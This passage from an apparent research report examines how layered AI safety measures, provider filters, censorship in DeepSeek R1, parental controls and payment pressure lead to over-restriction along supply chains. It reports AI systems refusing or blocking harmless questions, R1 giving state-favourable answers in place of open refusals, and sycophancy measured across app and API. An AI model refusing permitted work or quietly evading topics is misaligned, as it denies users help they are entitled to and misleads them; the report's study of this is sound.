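The cautious system prompt did more damage than any other single measure. It cannot block anything itself, but it made Vicuna refuse questions that the model would otherwise have answered.

The 60% is the share of prompts that at least one measure refused when the researchers tested each separately. The full system refused all of those prompts and 23 more that no measure had refused on its own. If the layers had acted independently, each refusing the same prompts as before, the full system would have refused only that 60%.

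Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the extra refusals to interactions between the measures. A filter either stops a question or lets it through unchanged, but the system prompt and the scrambling vote both change what the model receives. Vicuna might answer a question about kitchen knives when told to be cautious, and might answer a garbled version without that instruction, but might refuse when the question is garbled and it is also told to be cautious. The probes add to the problem because they read the model's activity while it processes altered text.

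Another of their results fits this explanation. The separate judging model had been associated with a 26% refusal rate on its own. When they removed this strict layer, the system still refused 82% of the matched prompts, almost the same share as before. A software firm that persuaded its cloud host to loosen a filter could also see little change if its own system prompt caused most of the refusals.

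The 81% prediction is too high a benchmark for independent errors. The researchers measured each layer with Vicuna behind it, so every rate in the table includes the 8% of prompts that Vicuna itself refuses, and the calculation counts those refusals seven times. Counting them once gives a prediction of about 68%. The layers' separate mistakes covered only 60% of the prompts because they overlapped somewhat, but interactions between the layers then more than offset this reduction.

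These rates are not a forecast for current products. Vicuna is weak by today's standards, the prompts were deliberately awkward, and few companies would stack seven measures that can each block a question. The thresholds also suited the test poorly. Alotaibi and Ahmed set the middle probe to block about 1% of ordinary instructions, but it blocked 26% of the matched prompts. When they repeated the experiment with Llama 2, the model alone refused half of the matched prompts and the full system refused all of them, so that run could not show how the layers combine.

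The interaction itself is harder to dismiss, because the researchers compared the separate layers and the full system on the same prompts. The stacking formula doesn't account for it because it treats error rates as fixed. One firm's system prompt can change how often another firm's model refuses, and neither firm would discover this by testing only its own layer.

### Who adds the layers

In each of these three studies, one team assembled the whole system, chose the thresholds and saw all the results. A company in that position would notice if its product refused 83% of harmless questions, and would remove some layers. In a supply chain, the host may see only its own filter's decisions, and the software firm may see only that a question failed. Excess layers could therefore last longer than they would inside one company. On the other hand, these experiments couldn't show whether firms would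 rely on each other's filters, because the researchers decided which layers to switch on.

The researchers also didn't vary the consequences anyone would face for a mistake. Their results show that layers compound, but not that liability pressure leads firms to add them. A filter can be worth having without the threat of a lawsuit. In Cognetti and Krishnamachari's test, the small model on its own answered 73.2% of the harmful prompts, and the input filter that caused 24 false refusals cut this to 2.4%.

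## Audits of one AI model sold through several channels

The layered-filter experiments took place in laboratories, where one team controlled every layer. To find out what real companies add, a researcher can send the same harmless questions to the model provider's own API (the connection through which other companies' software reaches the model) and to a reseller's version of the same model. A consistent difference in refusals is evidence that the reseller has changed something.

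The totals alone can hide much of that change. Suppose the provider's version refuses 50 of 1,000 harmless questions and the reseller's refuses 80, with 40 questions refused by both. The total rises by only 30, but the reseller's version refuses 40 questions that the provider's version answers, and answers 10 that the provider's version refuses.

### What DeepSeek's model carries with it

Chinese models are the clearest case for this method because the source of the pressure is known. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, note that Chinese rules require AI services to conform to state ideology and bar politically sensitive content. Companies that don't comply face penalties. Restrictions that a Chinese company applies only in its own service should disappear when a foreign host runs the model, while restrictions trained into the model will remain.

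DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published the weights of its R1 model, so anyone with enough computing power can run R1 without using DeepSeek's service. In *R1dacted* (2025), Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues found that R1 still censored its answers when run this way.

The researchers collected questions about topics that China censors, some from Reddit and Twitter and some written by another AI model, then discarded every question that any of three non-Chinese models treated as unsafe. This step mattered because many prompts in an existing set of 1,156 on Chinese political topics were harmful in themselves, and OpenAI's o3-mini-high had refused about 83% of the set. The filtering left about 10,030 questions that R1 censored and the other models did not.

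R1 openly refused only 2.7% of these questions. It answered the other 97.3% with a standard response favourable to the Chinese government, without the written reasoning it normally produces first. An audit that counted only refusals would have missed nearly all of this censorship. The study can't show how often R1 censors political questions in general, because the researchers kept only the questions it had censored.

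Qiu and colleagues tested R1 through DeepSeek's own API in early 2025. They asked it, mostly in Chinese, to comment on 646 topics from articles that the Chinese authorities had suppressed. The service gave no answer for 12 topics, returning the error "Content Exists Risk" for four and a blank for the other eight. For another 72 topics, R1 used at least one of the topic's keywords in its reasoning but none in its answer. Neither problem occurred with 20 comparison topics, such as global warming.

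The error messages came from DeepSeek's service, since a model on its own doesn't return errors like these. The 72 evasive answers could come from R1's training or from a filter between the reasoning and the answer, and DeepSeek's technical report doesn't make clear whether such a filter exists. Counting keywords is also crude, because an answer can address a topic in other words. Still, only 12 of the 84 cases were outright blocks. Along with the results from privately run copies, this suggests that much of the restriction is in the model itself, although the two studies used different questions and mostly different languages.

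### Blocks that the service adds

Other Chinese companies' services reject some requests outright. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026) put ten questions about Taiwan to 17 models in Chinese and English. For several questions, including "When is Taiwan's National Day?", Alibaba's Qwen3 Max returned only an error code meaning that a server had rejected the request. When the model did answer, it called Taiwan "an inalienable part of China".

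Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, attributes the errors to filtering on the server. This is plausible, but Ko accessed every model through OpenRouter, a routing service, and acknowledges that it may apply its own filters. Sending the same questions directly to Alibaba would have helped show which company was responsible.

More detailed evidence came by accident from a guessing game in *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (Potash, 2026). The game gave six models batches of up to 1,024 opening paragraphs from randomly chosen Wikipedia articles. Two Chinese services, Moonshot and Z.ai, rejected the largest batches without identifying the offending text. Potash found that text by repeatedly halving a batch and resubmitting the parts, which took 105 requests for Moonshot's largest batch.

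Moonshot had objected to three paragraphs. They described a class of Taiwanese frigates, a Chinese intellectual purged in the Anti-Rightist Campaign, and Simon Cheng, a Hong Kong activist whom the Chinese authorities detained in 2019. Z.ai also rejected the paragraph about Cheng. Potash stopped searching there, so Z.ai might have rejected the other two as well. The four American services in the study rejected none of the paragraphs.

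The paragraph about Cheng mentioned an accusation of soliciting prostitutes, so a filter for sexual content might have blocked it. Z.ai accepted the paragraph after Potash deleted the sentence containing the accusation. But that sentence also described Cheng's detention, so the test couldn't show whether the filter was sexual or political. The other two paragraphs contained nothing comparable to the accusation, so a political filter is more likely to have blocked those.

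Moonshot's filter rejected only three paragraphs in 1,024, but one such paragraph is enough to block everything sent with it. If an application attached 100 random Wikipedia paragraphs to each question and the filter worked consistently, the filter would reject about one question in four. The filter was inconsistent, however, and one of the eight games with the largest batch finished normally.

It is unclear whether Chinese law required Moonshot to block an encyclopaedia entry about a frigate. If it did, the block was not over-restriction by Moonshot, even if the text was harmless. Otherwise, Moonshot may have blocked the text as part of a safety margin beyond what the law required.

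### What foreign hosts keep or remove

A foreign host that runs R1 unchanged keeps the restrictions in the model's weights, even if no law or contract requires it to. Qiu and colleagues warn that products built on the model can inherit these restrictions without anyone noticing. A user could then get a censored answer from a company that has never faced Chinese liability pressure or decided to censor anything.

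Some hosts have loosened restrictions instead. Ko notes that Perplexity, an American AI search company, has offered a less censored version of DeepSeek. Restrictions in the service itself should be easier to escape, because a host that runs the weights on its own computers doesn't send questions through the Chinese company's filter, though it may add its own.

None of these studies sent the same political questions to the same weights at a Chinese host and a foreign one, so they can't show how much restriction foreign hosts keep, add or remove overall. Finding enough hosts for such a test should not be difficult. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) counted 24 services that offered at least one DeepSeek model in late 2025. It compared their prices, speeds and technical behaviour, but not their refusals.

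Their work also shows that an auditor can't treat every failed request as censorship, because some services returned the wrong error code or an error with no explanation. The eight blank answers from DeepSeek's API could therefore include technical failures. Repeating each question, and mixing in neutral questions of the same length, would help distinguish technical failures from deliberate blocks.

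### Claude and the puzzles

*EnigmaForge* (Eisner, 2026), a US benchmark, tested 25 models on logic puzzles hidden in fictional letters, receipts and logbooks. The model provider's content filter blocked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on 585 of 600 attempts.

| Claude model | Attempts blocked, of 600 | Share blocked |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fable 5.1 | 585 | 97.5% |
| Fable 5 | 206 | 34.3% |
| Opus 5 | 176 | 29.3% |
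| Sonnet 5 | 155 | 25.8% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 0% |

Wording or format seems to have affected whether models answered, since Opus 5 answered none of the 120 puzzles in formal notation but accepted some of those written as prose. The puzzles were not too hard for Fable 5.1, which scored at least 0.91 out of 1 for recovering the facts in the 14 it answered. The testing software probably did not cause the missing answers, since Haiku 4.5 answered all 600 puzzles.

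These figures are weak evidence about ordinary use. A program generated all the puzzles from similar templates, so the 585 blocks may reflect one mistake repeated hundreds of times. The benchmark shows that a provider's filter can make a model useless for a harmless task, but it used only one channel for each model, so it doesn't show whether a reseller would have made the problem better or worse.

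Anthropic's newest models would allow a cleaner comparison. According to the company's November 2026 launch announcement, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos. If Mythos consistently answers a harmless question that Fable blocks, the safeguards are almost certainly the reason.

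Eisner tested neither model, so *EnigmaForge* provides no false-refusal rate for the pair. Refusal rates from everyday traffic wouldn't be a fair substitute, because Mythos's approved users probably ask different questions than the general public does. A researcher with access to both models would need to send them the same harmless questions on biology and security. The results would also show what a small deployer loses if it can't get approval for Mythos.

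### ChatGPT's parental controls

OpenAI adds further controls when a parent links their account to a child's. Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues (2026) tested these controls in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System*. They first used the API to develop questions in seven risk areas, including pornography, health and malware. People then typed the questions into ChatGPT from a child account and checked the linked parent's inbox for alerts.

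The researchers report that the system often blocked harmless school questions, including anatomy homework, historical analysis that quoted slurs, and a question about how not to get hacked. Blocking was worst when a question contained a keyword from a risk area, even if its educational purpose was obvious. The system did not notify parents of these refusals, so a parent who might have relaxed the settings had no reason to.

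The controls also missed risks, so the same product can restrict too much in some places while warning too little in others. Parents received no alerts about privacy violations, fraud, hate speech or malware. The current version of ChatGPT did, however, let through less inappropriate material than older models.

ChatGPT might refuse some of these questions for adults too, so a researcher would have to ask them again with the parental controls off and compare the answers before attributing the blocked homework to the controls. The questions are also artificial, since an AI model wrote the first drafts and nobody checked them against how real children write.

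### Consumer apps and APIs

Many researchers compare a company's consumer app with its API because both are easy to access. One would expect the app to be stricter because it carries the company's name, anyone can use it, and the company can leave some of the API's safety work to its business customers.

Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues found some support for this in *Dual Standards* (2026). In one week of October 2025, they sent 100 sensitive prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5 through both the API and the web app. Using OpenAI's GPT-4o as a judge, they found moderation in 18% of cases in each app, compared with 9% through the API for Gemini and 13% through the API for GPT-5.

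The other judges often disagreed about individual answers. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 matched the human reviewers only 14% of the time on which version of ChatGPT had moderated more. A separate classifier, which rated each answer on its own, found far more moderation overall, in 82% of app answers and 58% of API answers. The evidence that the apps were stricter is therefore better than the evidence on how much stricter they were. Some prompts were openly harmful, including one that asked how to kill a country's leader, so not every moderated answer was a false refusal.

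The gap varied by subject. Lantern, a site that summarises research, reports that Gemini's app was seven times as likely as its API to moderate prompts about sexuality, while the API was stricter on a mixed group of topics such as violence and drugs. With only 20 prompts per subject, a ratio of seven could depend on a few answers. But if the difference is real, the sexual-health charity could get more useful answers from a chatbot built on the API than its users would from the Gemini app.

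An earlier comparison, Proof News' *The Multiple Faces of Claude AI*, found the reverse. Asked whether climate change is a hoax, Claude's API replied that there were reasonable arguments on both sides, while Anthropic's chatbot firmly rejected the idea. The API also declined at first to advise a journalist on whether to accept a bribe. Yet Anthropic and Meta had told Proof News that the election safeguards in their chatbots did not extend to their APIs. An API can therefore have fewer safeguards than an app and still decline some questions more often.

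Studies of other behaviour also give mixed results. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), the ChatGPT-4o app referred users to help 40 times as often as the API did. With ChatGPT-5, the gap was much smaller, and the app behaved slightly worse overall than the API. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) scored models on how far they validated a pseudo-scientific claim. GPT-4.1 scored 22 points higher through the API than on the web, but Gemini 3 Pro scored 21 points lower.

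*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) found that three of four models were more sycophantic, or eager to please the user, in the app than through the API. But on one measure, moral sycophancy, DeepSeek's rate was lower in the app (43.0%) than through the API (82.3%). API results are therefore a poor guide to how an app will behave, though neither result concerns refusals.

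Even a perfect comparison of this kind would be weak evidence about supply chains, because the same company controls both the app and the API. It could show that a model provider adds restrictions when it also acts as the deployer, but not how an independent deployer responds to pressure from a provider.

### Differences that look like caution

*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) gives the best account of what can go wrong in these comparisons. The study compared apps and APIs for seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It measured accuracy, but the same difficulties apply to measuring refusals.

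Apps add hidden system prompts, and a cautious system prompt can greatly increase refusals. Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce these prompts by adding publicly circulating versions to their API requests. This made the API's answers about as inconsistent as the app's, but the average accuracy gap between the two only fell from 6.5 to 6.4 percentage points. Either the copied prompts were incomplete or something else caused most of the gap.

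A company may also route requests to different versions of a model without telling anyone. Wang and colleagues used one network and the same type of subscription for all of a company's accounts, but they could not rule out hidden experiments on users or confirm that a model with the same name was identical in both channels.

Timing also affects audit results, because companies update their products. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracks how OpenAI's systems moderate Wikipedia pages. The study switched from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 in August 2025, so a change in its results that month could reflect the new model rather than a new policy. To avoid this problem, Wang and colleagues sent each question to every channel within seconds.

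Chance alone produces some differences. When Wang and colleagues asked the same question twice in an app, the answer changed between right and wrong about 5% of the time. If refusals vary as much, about five of 100 answers would change even within the same channel, though some of the changes would cancel out. The gap between ChatGPT's app and API, as measured by GPT-4o, was also five prompts in 100, so that result in particular needs repeating.

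A reseller can also sell one model under another's name. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with obscure factual questions that the genuine model answers consistently, even if wrongly. Other models tend to give different answers. The test flags a reseller's version if it disagrees with the genuine model much more often than the genuine model disagrees with itself.

In controlled trials, this test caught all 155 substitutions that might save a reseller money or effort, and it raised no false alarms in 16 trials with the genuine model. On six resale platforms, it flagged 7 of 28 model offerings, two of them close to the threshold. Six of the seven were Claude models. In the most extreme case, a platform's Claude Opus 4.6 gave a different answer from the genuine model 47.9% of the time, compared with 4.3% when the researchers asked the genuine model again.

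A flag means only that the answers don't match, and Fang and colleagues do not claim to have proved substitution. But the prices also suggest it. Among seven platforms that sold Opus 4.6 at two prices, the test flagged the cheaper version on five and the more expensive one on one. If a reseller swaps Claude for a cheaper model that refuses more questions, an auditor could mistake cost-cutting for fear of liability. A cheap model with weak safeguards could give the opposite impression. Each test costs at most about $0.67 once the researcher has built the set of questions.

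### Following one model through three firms

None of these audits follows one model through three successive firms. The comparisons of apps and APIs involve one company, the tests of resellers involve two, and most of the audits of Chinese models use a single channel. To settle whether caution grows along the chain, an audit would need to test the charity's chatbot at every stage.

| Version the researcher tests | What it shows |
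|---|---|
| The model on its provider's API, without instructions | How much the provider restricts |
| The same model through the cloud host, with default settings | What the host adds or removes |
| The host's version with the software firm's instructions and filters | What the software firm adds or removes |
| The finished chatbot on the charity's website | What the charity adds or removes |

Clinicians would first confirm that the questions were harmless and could be answered safely. The test set should include real user questions, because awkward test questions inflate the refusal rate. It should also include requests that the provider's rules ban, to detect attenuation. To tell amplification from pass-through, the researcher would need the written rules that the firm at each stage received from its supplier.

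The researcher would send every question to all four versions at nearly the same time, repeat it several times, and check that the model was genuine. About 1,000 harmless questions per version would give roughly an 80% chance of detecting a rise in refusals from 5% to 8%. Comparing the versions question by question could reduce the number of questions needed. The researcher should also run the software firm's instructions directly on the provider's API, because layers can interact.

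One charity's chatbot could be unusual, so the audit would have to cover many products built by different software firms. Even then, it would measure only how much each firm restricts its product, not why. To test for liability pressure, a provider could promise a randomly chosen half of the firms to block individual users who break its rules and not to close the firms' accounts without warning. If fear of losing their accounts makes firms too cautious, products from the firms that received the promise should start refusing fewer harmless questions than products from the other firms.

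## Case reports of pressure passed from firm to firm

Journalists and the companies themselves have described pressure passing along chains of three or more firms, though no audit has followed one model through that many. Their accounts include details that a refusal rate can't capture, such as who contacted whom, what they demanded and how quickly the next firm reacted. Some also quote the rule that a firm received, which is needed for the test for amplification.

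Case reports can't show how often firms pass on or amplify liability pressure, because reporters look for surprising events. Suppose 1,000 firms receive a demand to remove something, and 50 of them remove more than the demand covers. If the press covers half of those 50 and one in 100 of the rest, about 35 stories will appear, 25 of them about overreactions. Amplification will look like the normal response even though it happened in only 5% of cases. Firms that ignore a demand or a rule also tend to stay out of the news, unless someone tests their products.

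### Edublogs

In 2012 Edublogs hosted blogs for teachers and students on servers it rented from ServerBeach. Five years earlier, a teacher had posted a copy of the Beck Hopelessness Scale, a 20-question psychological test from 1974, for his class. The publisher Pearson charged $120 for the test.

Pearson sent its copyright complaint to ServerBeach rather than Edublogs, according to Infopackets' *Massive Edublogs Site Taken Offline by Complaint*. ServerBeach told Edublogs to remove the test, and Edublogs made the page unavailable to the public. At that point, neither firm had done more than Pearson asked.

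The following month, ServerBeach found another copy of the test in Edublogs' cache, which stores temporary copies so that pages load faster. The Mary Sue's *1.5 Million Educational Blogs Taken Down Over Single DMCA Notice* explains that the public could no longer easily reach the file, but ServerBeach took the entire network offline. The network was down for nearly an hour on 10 October while ServerBeach confirmed that the test was gone, according to EdWeek Market Brief's *Pearson Apologizes for Disabling 1.4 Million Education Blogs*.

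In WPMU DEV's *ServerBeach Takes 1.45 Million Edublogs Offline*, the company behind Edublogs said that ServerBeach had switched off the servers for its 1,451,943 blogs without notice, less than 12 hours after emailing a complaint. Other accounts say Edublogs had 24 hours and didn't answer. According to Gizmodo, Edublogs insisted it had never had a chance to solve the problem. That can be true only of the cached copy, because Edublogs had already dealt with the original page. Pearson expressed "deep regret" and blamed ServerBeach for going far beyond a request about one item.

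The host clearly amplified the pressure here. The teacher's copy may well have infringed Pearson's copyright, so removing it wasn't over-restriction, but the complaint was no reason to block everyone else's blogs. ServerBeach may have had no quick way to delete a single file from a customer's cache, but it could still have phoned the customer first.

Fear of liability may not fully explain the shutdown. Edublogs paid ServerBeach $6,954.37 a month, or about $83,000 a year, so the host had far more reason to protect it than a customer worth a few cents. ServerBeach seems to have followed a standard procedure that nobody stopped, rather than carefully deciding to risk that income over a $120 questionnaire. An AI provider that suspends accounts automatically could make the same mistake with a valuable customer.

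### Steam and itch.io

Payments for online games pass through more firms. Mastercard runs a network that connects the buyer's bank to the seller's bank, called the acquirer. A payment processor such as Stripe usually stands between the acquirer and the shop. The shop then pays the people who made the games.

In 2025 the Australian campaign group Collective Shout objected to *No Mercy*, a game that simulated rape. According to Console & PC Gaming, the group gathered 70,000 signatures to remove the game from Steam, Valve's online game shop, and then identified nearly 500 other games with themes such as rape, incest and child abuse. On 11 July the group wrote to Mastercard, Visa, PayPal and three other payment companies. 404 Media quotes its request that they "cease processing payments on gaming platforms" that hosted such games. A payment company that followed this wording exactly would have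 stopped processing payments for every game on those platforms, including games the group had not objected to.

404 Media asked the organisations that co-signed the letter whether they had tried to verify its accusations, and none replied. Steam changed its rules four days after the letter. Eight days after that, the smaller shop itch.io hid all its adult games.

| Firm or group | Demand it received | What it did |
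|---|---|---|
| Card networks, including Mastercard | Stop payments to platforms with the disputed games | Mastercard denies requiring any restrictions; Valve reports that it contacted processors and banks |
| Processors and their banks | Follow Mastercard's Rule 5.12.7, according to Valve | Rejected Valve's policy of selling legal games |
| Steam | Follow the processors' rules | Adopted a new rule and removed games |
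| itch.io | Address concerns about "some content" | Hid all adult pages from browsing and search |
| Game makers | Meet the processors' rules | Some lost sales pages, others lost visibility |

Mastercard denied responsibility on 1 August in *Clarifying recent headlines on gaming content* (2025). It said that it had not evaluated any game or required restrictions on any game platform, and that "we allow all lawful purchases on our network."

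Valve gave a different account in PC Gamer's *Mastercard deflects blame for NSFW games being taken down*. It said Mastercard had communicated with the processors and acquiring banks but not directly with Valve, despite Valve's request. Valve said it told the processors that its policy since 2018 had been to try to distribute legal games, and that they rejected this, citing Rule 5.12.7 and the possible damage to Mastercard's brand.

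Mastercard's Rule 5.12.7 forbids illegal transactions and those that, "in the sole discretion of the Corporation", may damage the company's goodwill. Its examples include images of non-consensual sexual behaviour that are patently offensive and lack serious artistic value. The rule can therefore forbid lawful purchases, which doesn't match Mastercard's statement that it allows all of them.

The two accounts conflict less on what Mastercard did. It may never have looked at a game or ordered anyone to remove one, because the rule made that unnecessary. PC Gamer notes that acquirers who fail to act on complaints face significant penalties. Since only Mastercard decides what damages its brand, an acquirer can't know in advance where the limit is. Calfee and Craswell would expect a firm to keep a safety margin under these conditions.

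It is unclear whether the processors went beyond Mastercard's rule. A game that simulates rape arguably fits the rule's own examples, so a demand to remove it would just pass the rule on, but demands for wider removals might go beyond it. The messages between Mastercard, the banks and the processors, which would settle this, are not public.

Two other facts suggest that the processors had some choice. First, Mastercard can give specific instructions, as it did in 2022 when it directed banks to suspend card payments at TrafficJunky, an advertising business connected to the pornography site Pornhub (Mastercard, 2022). Second, some processors that accept major cards are more willing to serve sellers of adult games. PC Gamer names Verotel and CCBill, which the International Game Developers Association had recommended as alternatives to "overly risk-averse financial partners". If those firms can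 handle such sales under the card networks' rules, a stricter processor is probably adding limits of its own.

Steam then passed a vague rule on to game makers in even vaguer form. PC Gamer's *Steam's got a new rule* quotes a ban on content that "may violate the rules and standards" of payment processors, card networks, banks or internet network providers. The word "may" lets Steam remove a game that breaks no processor's rule. Valve didn't list the forbidden themes, so developers had to guess what a bank might object to. Collective Shout credited its campaign with the removal of hundreds of games, though as a campaign group it has reason to publicise that figure.

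### Why itch.io went further than Steam

On 23 July itch.io hid every adult page from browsing and search, whether or not its content resembled the games in the complaint. PC Gamer reported that the hidden games included an award-winning independent title. *No Mercy* wasn't among them, because itch.io had banned it in April.

Itch.io gave its reasons in *Update on NSFW content* (2025). Steam approves each page before it appears, so it could find particular games. Anyone can publish on itch.io, which had more than two million pages, and the company didn't trust creators' own labels enough to use them to search for the disputed themes. It also called itself a small company with limited ability to "push back".

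The situation itch.io described closely resembles the lost-context problem for a software firm whose clients share one account. Hiding one group of games protected other creators' income, because if PayPal had left, itch.io could no longer have sent money to many of its creators, including those who had never made an adult game.

Itch.io was still waiting for final decisions from Stripe and PayPal when it published this explanation on 28 July, so it had hidden the games before it knew exactly what they would require. This is strong evidence of amplification, though itch.io had a reasonable argument that a narrower search would have taken too long. The processors may also have demanded broader restrictions than itch.io's account suggests, and both shops had a reason to direct their customers' anger at payment companies.

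Hiding a page did less damage than deleting it, since people who had already bought a hidden game could still download it. On 31 July, itch.io posted an update about returning adult content to its listings. However, the review led to some permanent removals, and the company stopped accepting Stripe payments for adult content for the foreseeable future.

The longer-lasting change may be a new duty for creators. Itch.io planned to make them confirm that their adult content complied with the policies of every processor linked to their account. It also published a list of themes that card companies prohibit, but conceded that many were debatable. A careful creator might remove a scene that no bank had questioned, and counts of removed content would not include it.

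### Civitai and images of real people

Civitai lets people share AI models that generate images. Many of these are small add-ons that let a larger model depict one subject, such as a particular person's face. Users can download the models or pay to generate images on the site.

Much of what Civitai removed in 2025 was harmful, which makes its removal a poor example of over-restriction. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) examined 221,304 items on the site and found that 33,804, or 15.3%, were built to copy the appearance of real people. The targets were overwhelmingly women, according to *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), and people had used such models to make sexual images without the women's consent. A firm that stops this prevents harm, even if it acts because a payment company told it to.

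Civitai's suppliers had also been too lenient in the past. 404 Media had earlier found that executives at OctoML, which generated images for Civitai on Amazon's servers, had said some of the images "could be categorized as child pornography". OctoML and Civitai introduced new safeguards after the report. Because OctoML's executives already knew about the problem, publicity probably did more than knowledge alone to change the company's behaviour.

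The pressure in 2025 came from payment companies.

| Firm or group | Demand it received | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Civitai's card processor | Unknown | Asked for stricter rules, then stopped serving Civitai |
| Possible replacement processors | Unknown | Made removal of real-person content a condition of further talks, according to Civitai |
| Civitai | Satisfy both | Banned several themes, then all depictions of real people |
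| Model makers | Stop sharing the banned models there | Some users moved them to another site |

Civitai first banned depictions of incest, self-harm and several fetishes. It also banned images of hypnosis and of guns pointed at people, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. Some of these rules could affect harmless pictures, such as a scene from a detective story. Civitai still allowed images of real people but made them harder to find and stopped creators from earning money from them.

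These concessions did not satisfy the processor. Civitai's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) warned users that card payments would soon stop, then reported that the processor had left a day early "without warning". LA Weekly attributes the departure to discomfort with AI-generated explicit content. If so, Civitai could not have kept the account just by removing images of real people, because adult images of invented people would have remained.

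On 22 May Civitai banned all images of real people, however innocent. The ban covered politicians, influencers and even fan art of Indiana Jones that resembled Harrison Ford. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) describes the ban as a requirement for continuing talks with "specialist payment partners".

Civitai also cited new laws, including the Take It Down Act, which the US president had signed that week. That law covers intimate images published without consent, so it didn't require Civitai to remove a family-friendly picture of Indiana Jones. The ban amplified the legal pressure by going further than the law required. It may still have gone no further than the payment companies demanded, but only Civitai has described that demand.

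A narrower ban would have been hard to enforce. A model that reproduces an actress's face can make a film poster or a pornographic image, depending on what the user types. Civitai could have refused sexual requests in its own image generator, but it couldn't control what people did with a model after downloading it. The company said it was working on ways to verify a person's consent, which might eventually allow it to host some of the lawful models again.

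### Where the banned models went

Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Users uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, a more general platform for sharing AI models. They gave the copies names such as "Test model" to hide their purpose and built a separate website where people could look up the originals.

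Two of the re-uploaded models depicted Vladimir Putin and could have been used for political satire, but the vast majority depicted female celebrities. The ban therefore deprived users of some lawful material. People who wanted the abusive models could still get thousands of them, and the main effect on them may have been inconvenience.

Hugging Face's policy prohibited sexual content created without consent but did not explicitly prohibit models of real people. The company didn't answer 404 Media's questions. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) later searched Civitai and Hugging Face for words associated with abusive images and found more than 29,000 models. These are unconfirmed cases, because a word such as "realistic" doesn't prove that a model is abusive. In 2026 the non-profit AI Forensics found that Hugging Face still hosted tools for making sexual deepfakes, according to Engadget's *Hugging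 Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*.

Payment pressure did reach one of Civitai's closer rivals, Tensor.Art, another site for sharing image models. In July 2025 Tensor.Art announced "temporary" restrictions on pornography and real celebrities. It blamed payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* (2025). Two firms can therefore become stricter at the same time because they depend on the same kind of supplier, without either passing pressure to the other.

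### Stability AI changes its rules

That summer, Civitai also faced pressure from a model provider, Stability AI, whose Stable Diffusion image models are the basis for many of the models on Civitai. From 31 July 2025, Stability AI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) prohibited sexually explicit content, even when customers ran its models on their own computers or through another company's platform. The ban also covered content "relating to" sexual acts, which a cautious firm might read as including a sexual-health charity's drawing of how to use a condom.

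Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) describes a response that was too strict in one way and possibly too lenient in another. Civitai removed the affected Stability models from its image generator, which Stability's published policy didn't require, so users could no longer make even a landscape with them there. But it continued to offer 563 adapted models for download, leaving users to follow Stability's rule on their own computers.

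Civitai also deleted fewer than 6,000 adult images made with the affected models. Users could still make adult images with two older models, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, because Civitai concluded that the new restrictions did not apply to them. Civitai thus applied the rule broadly to models that few people used, but narrowly where a broad reading would have affected more users. This fits the idea that a firm restricts more when it has less to lose, although checking every request to the unpopular models may not have been worth the effort.

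In October 2025, the company found a way to keep adult content and still take card payments. It relaunched Civitai Green as a separate site without adult material and accepted cards there (Civitai, 2025). Civitai later named Stripe as the processor and credited its own moderation system for Stripe's approval. Civitai had an interest in praising that system, but separating the two sites also made each one's risks easier to judge. The software firm in the charity example could similarly ask for a separate account for each client, if its provider allowed it.

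Stripe's case shows that a firm can reject lawful customers because they belong to a familiar risky category and still miss harmful customers whose business looks like ordinary software. Mike Stabile of the Free Speech Coalition, an adult-industry trade group, told 404 Media that nearly a quarter of adult workers and businesses in the group's survey had reported a ban from Stripe. The group wants processors to accept its members, and its survey may have attracted people with complaints. 404 Media also found that Stripe had processed payments for AI sites that produced non-consensual pornography.

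### Character.AI after the lawsuits

Sometimes pressure reaches two firms in a chain without passing from one to the other. The Florida lawsuit over a boy's death gave both Character Technologies, which ran the Character.AI chatbots, and Google a reason to be more cautious.

In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would bar people under 18 from open-ended conversations with its chatbots. The consumer group Public Citizen called the decision right but belated. No court had ordered the company to exclude minors. The ban would stop a teenager from writing a harmless adventure story with a chatbot, but it would also prevent conversations that might encourage self-harm or an unhealthy attachment.

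Whether the complete ban was over-restriction depends partly on whether Character.AI could reliably separate teenagers' dangerous conversations from harmless ones. If it couldn't, the ban may have been the narrowest measure that worked. The company had also faced severe public criticism, so the timing alone doesn't show that the lawsuit caused the decision.

It also does not establish that Google demanded the ban. Google might have told Character.AI to act, or it might have left the decision to Character.AI and concentrated on its own legal defence. A letter from Google setting new conditions would be evidence that pressure passed down the chain, but the fact that both companies were defendants is not.

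Character.AI's rival OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT, without excluding teenagers, after the parents of another teenager sued it. It did so a month before Character.AI's ban, so its decision can't have been a reaction to the ban.

### A teddy bear that talked about sex

OpenAI was much less restrictive when other companies put its models in children's products. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, November 2025), a report for the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, describes tests of four AI toys. Sellers marketed AI toys for children aged 3 to 12, but the toys largely used the same technology as chatbots for adults. Some had safeguards, but these varied in quality and could fail completely.

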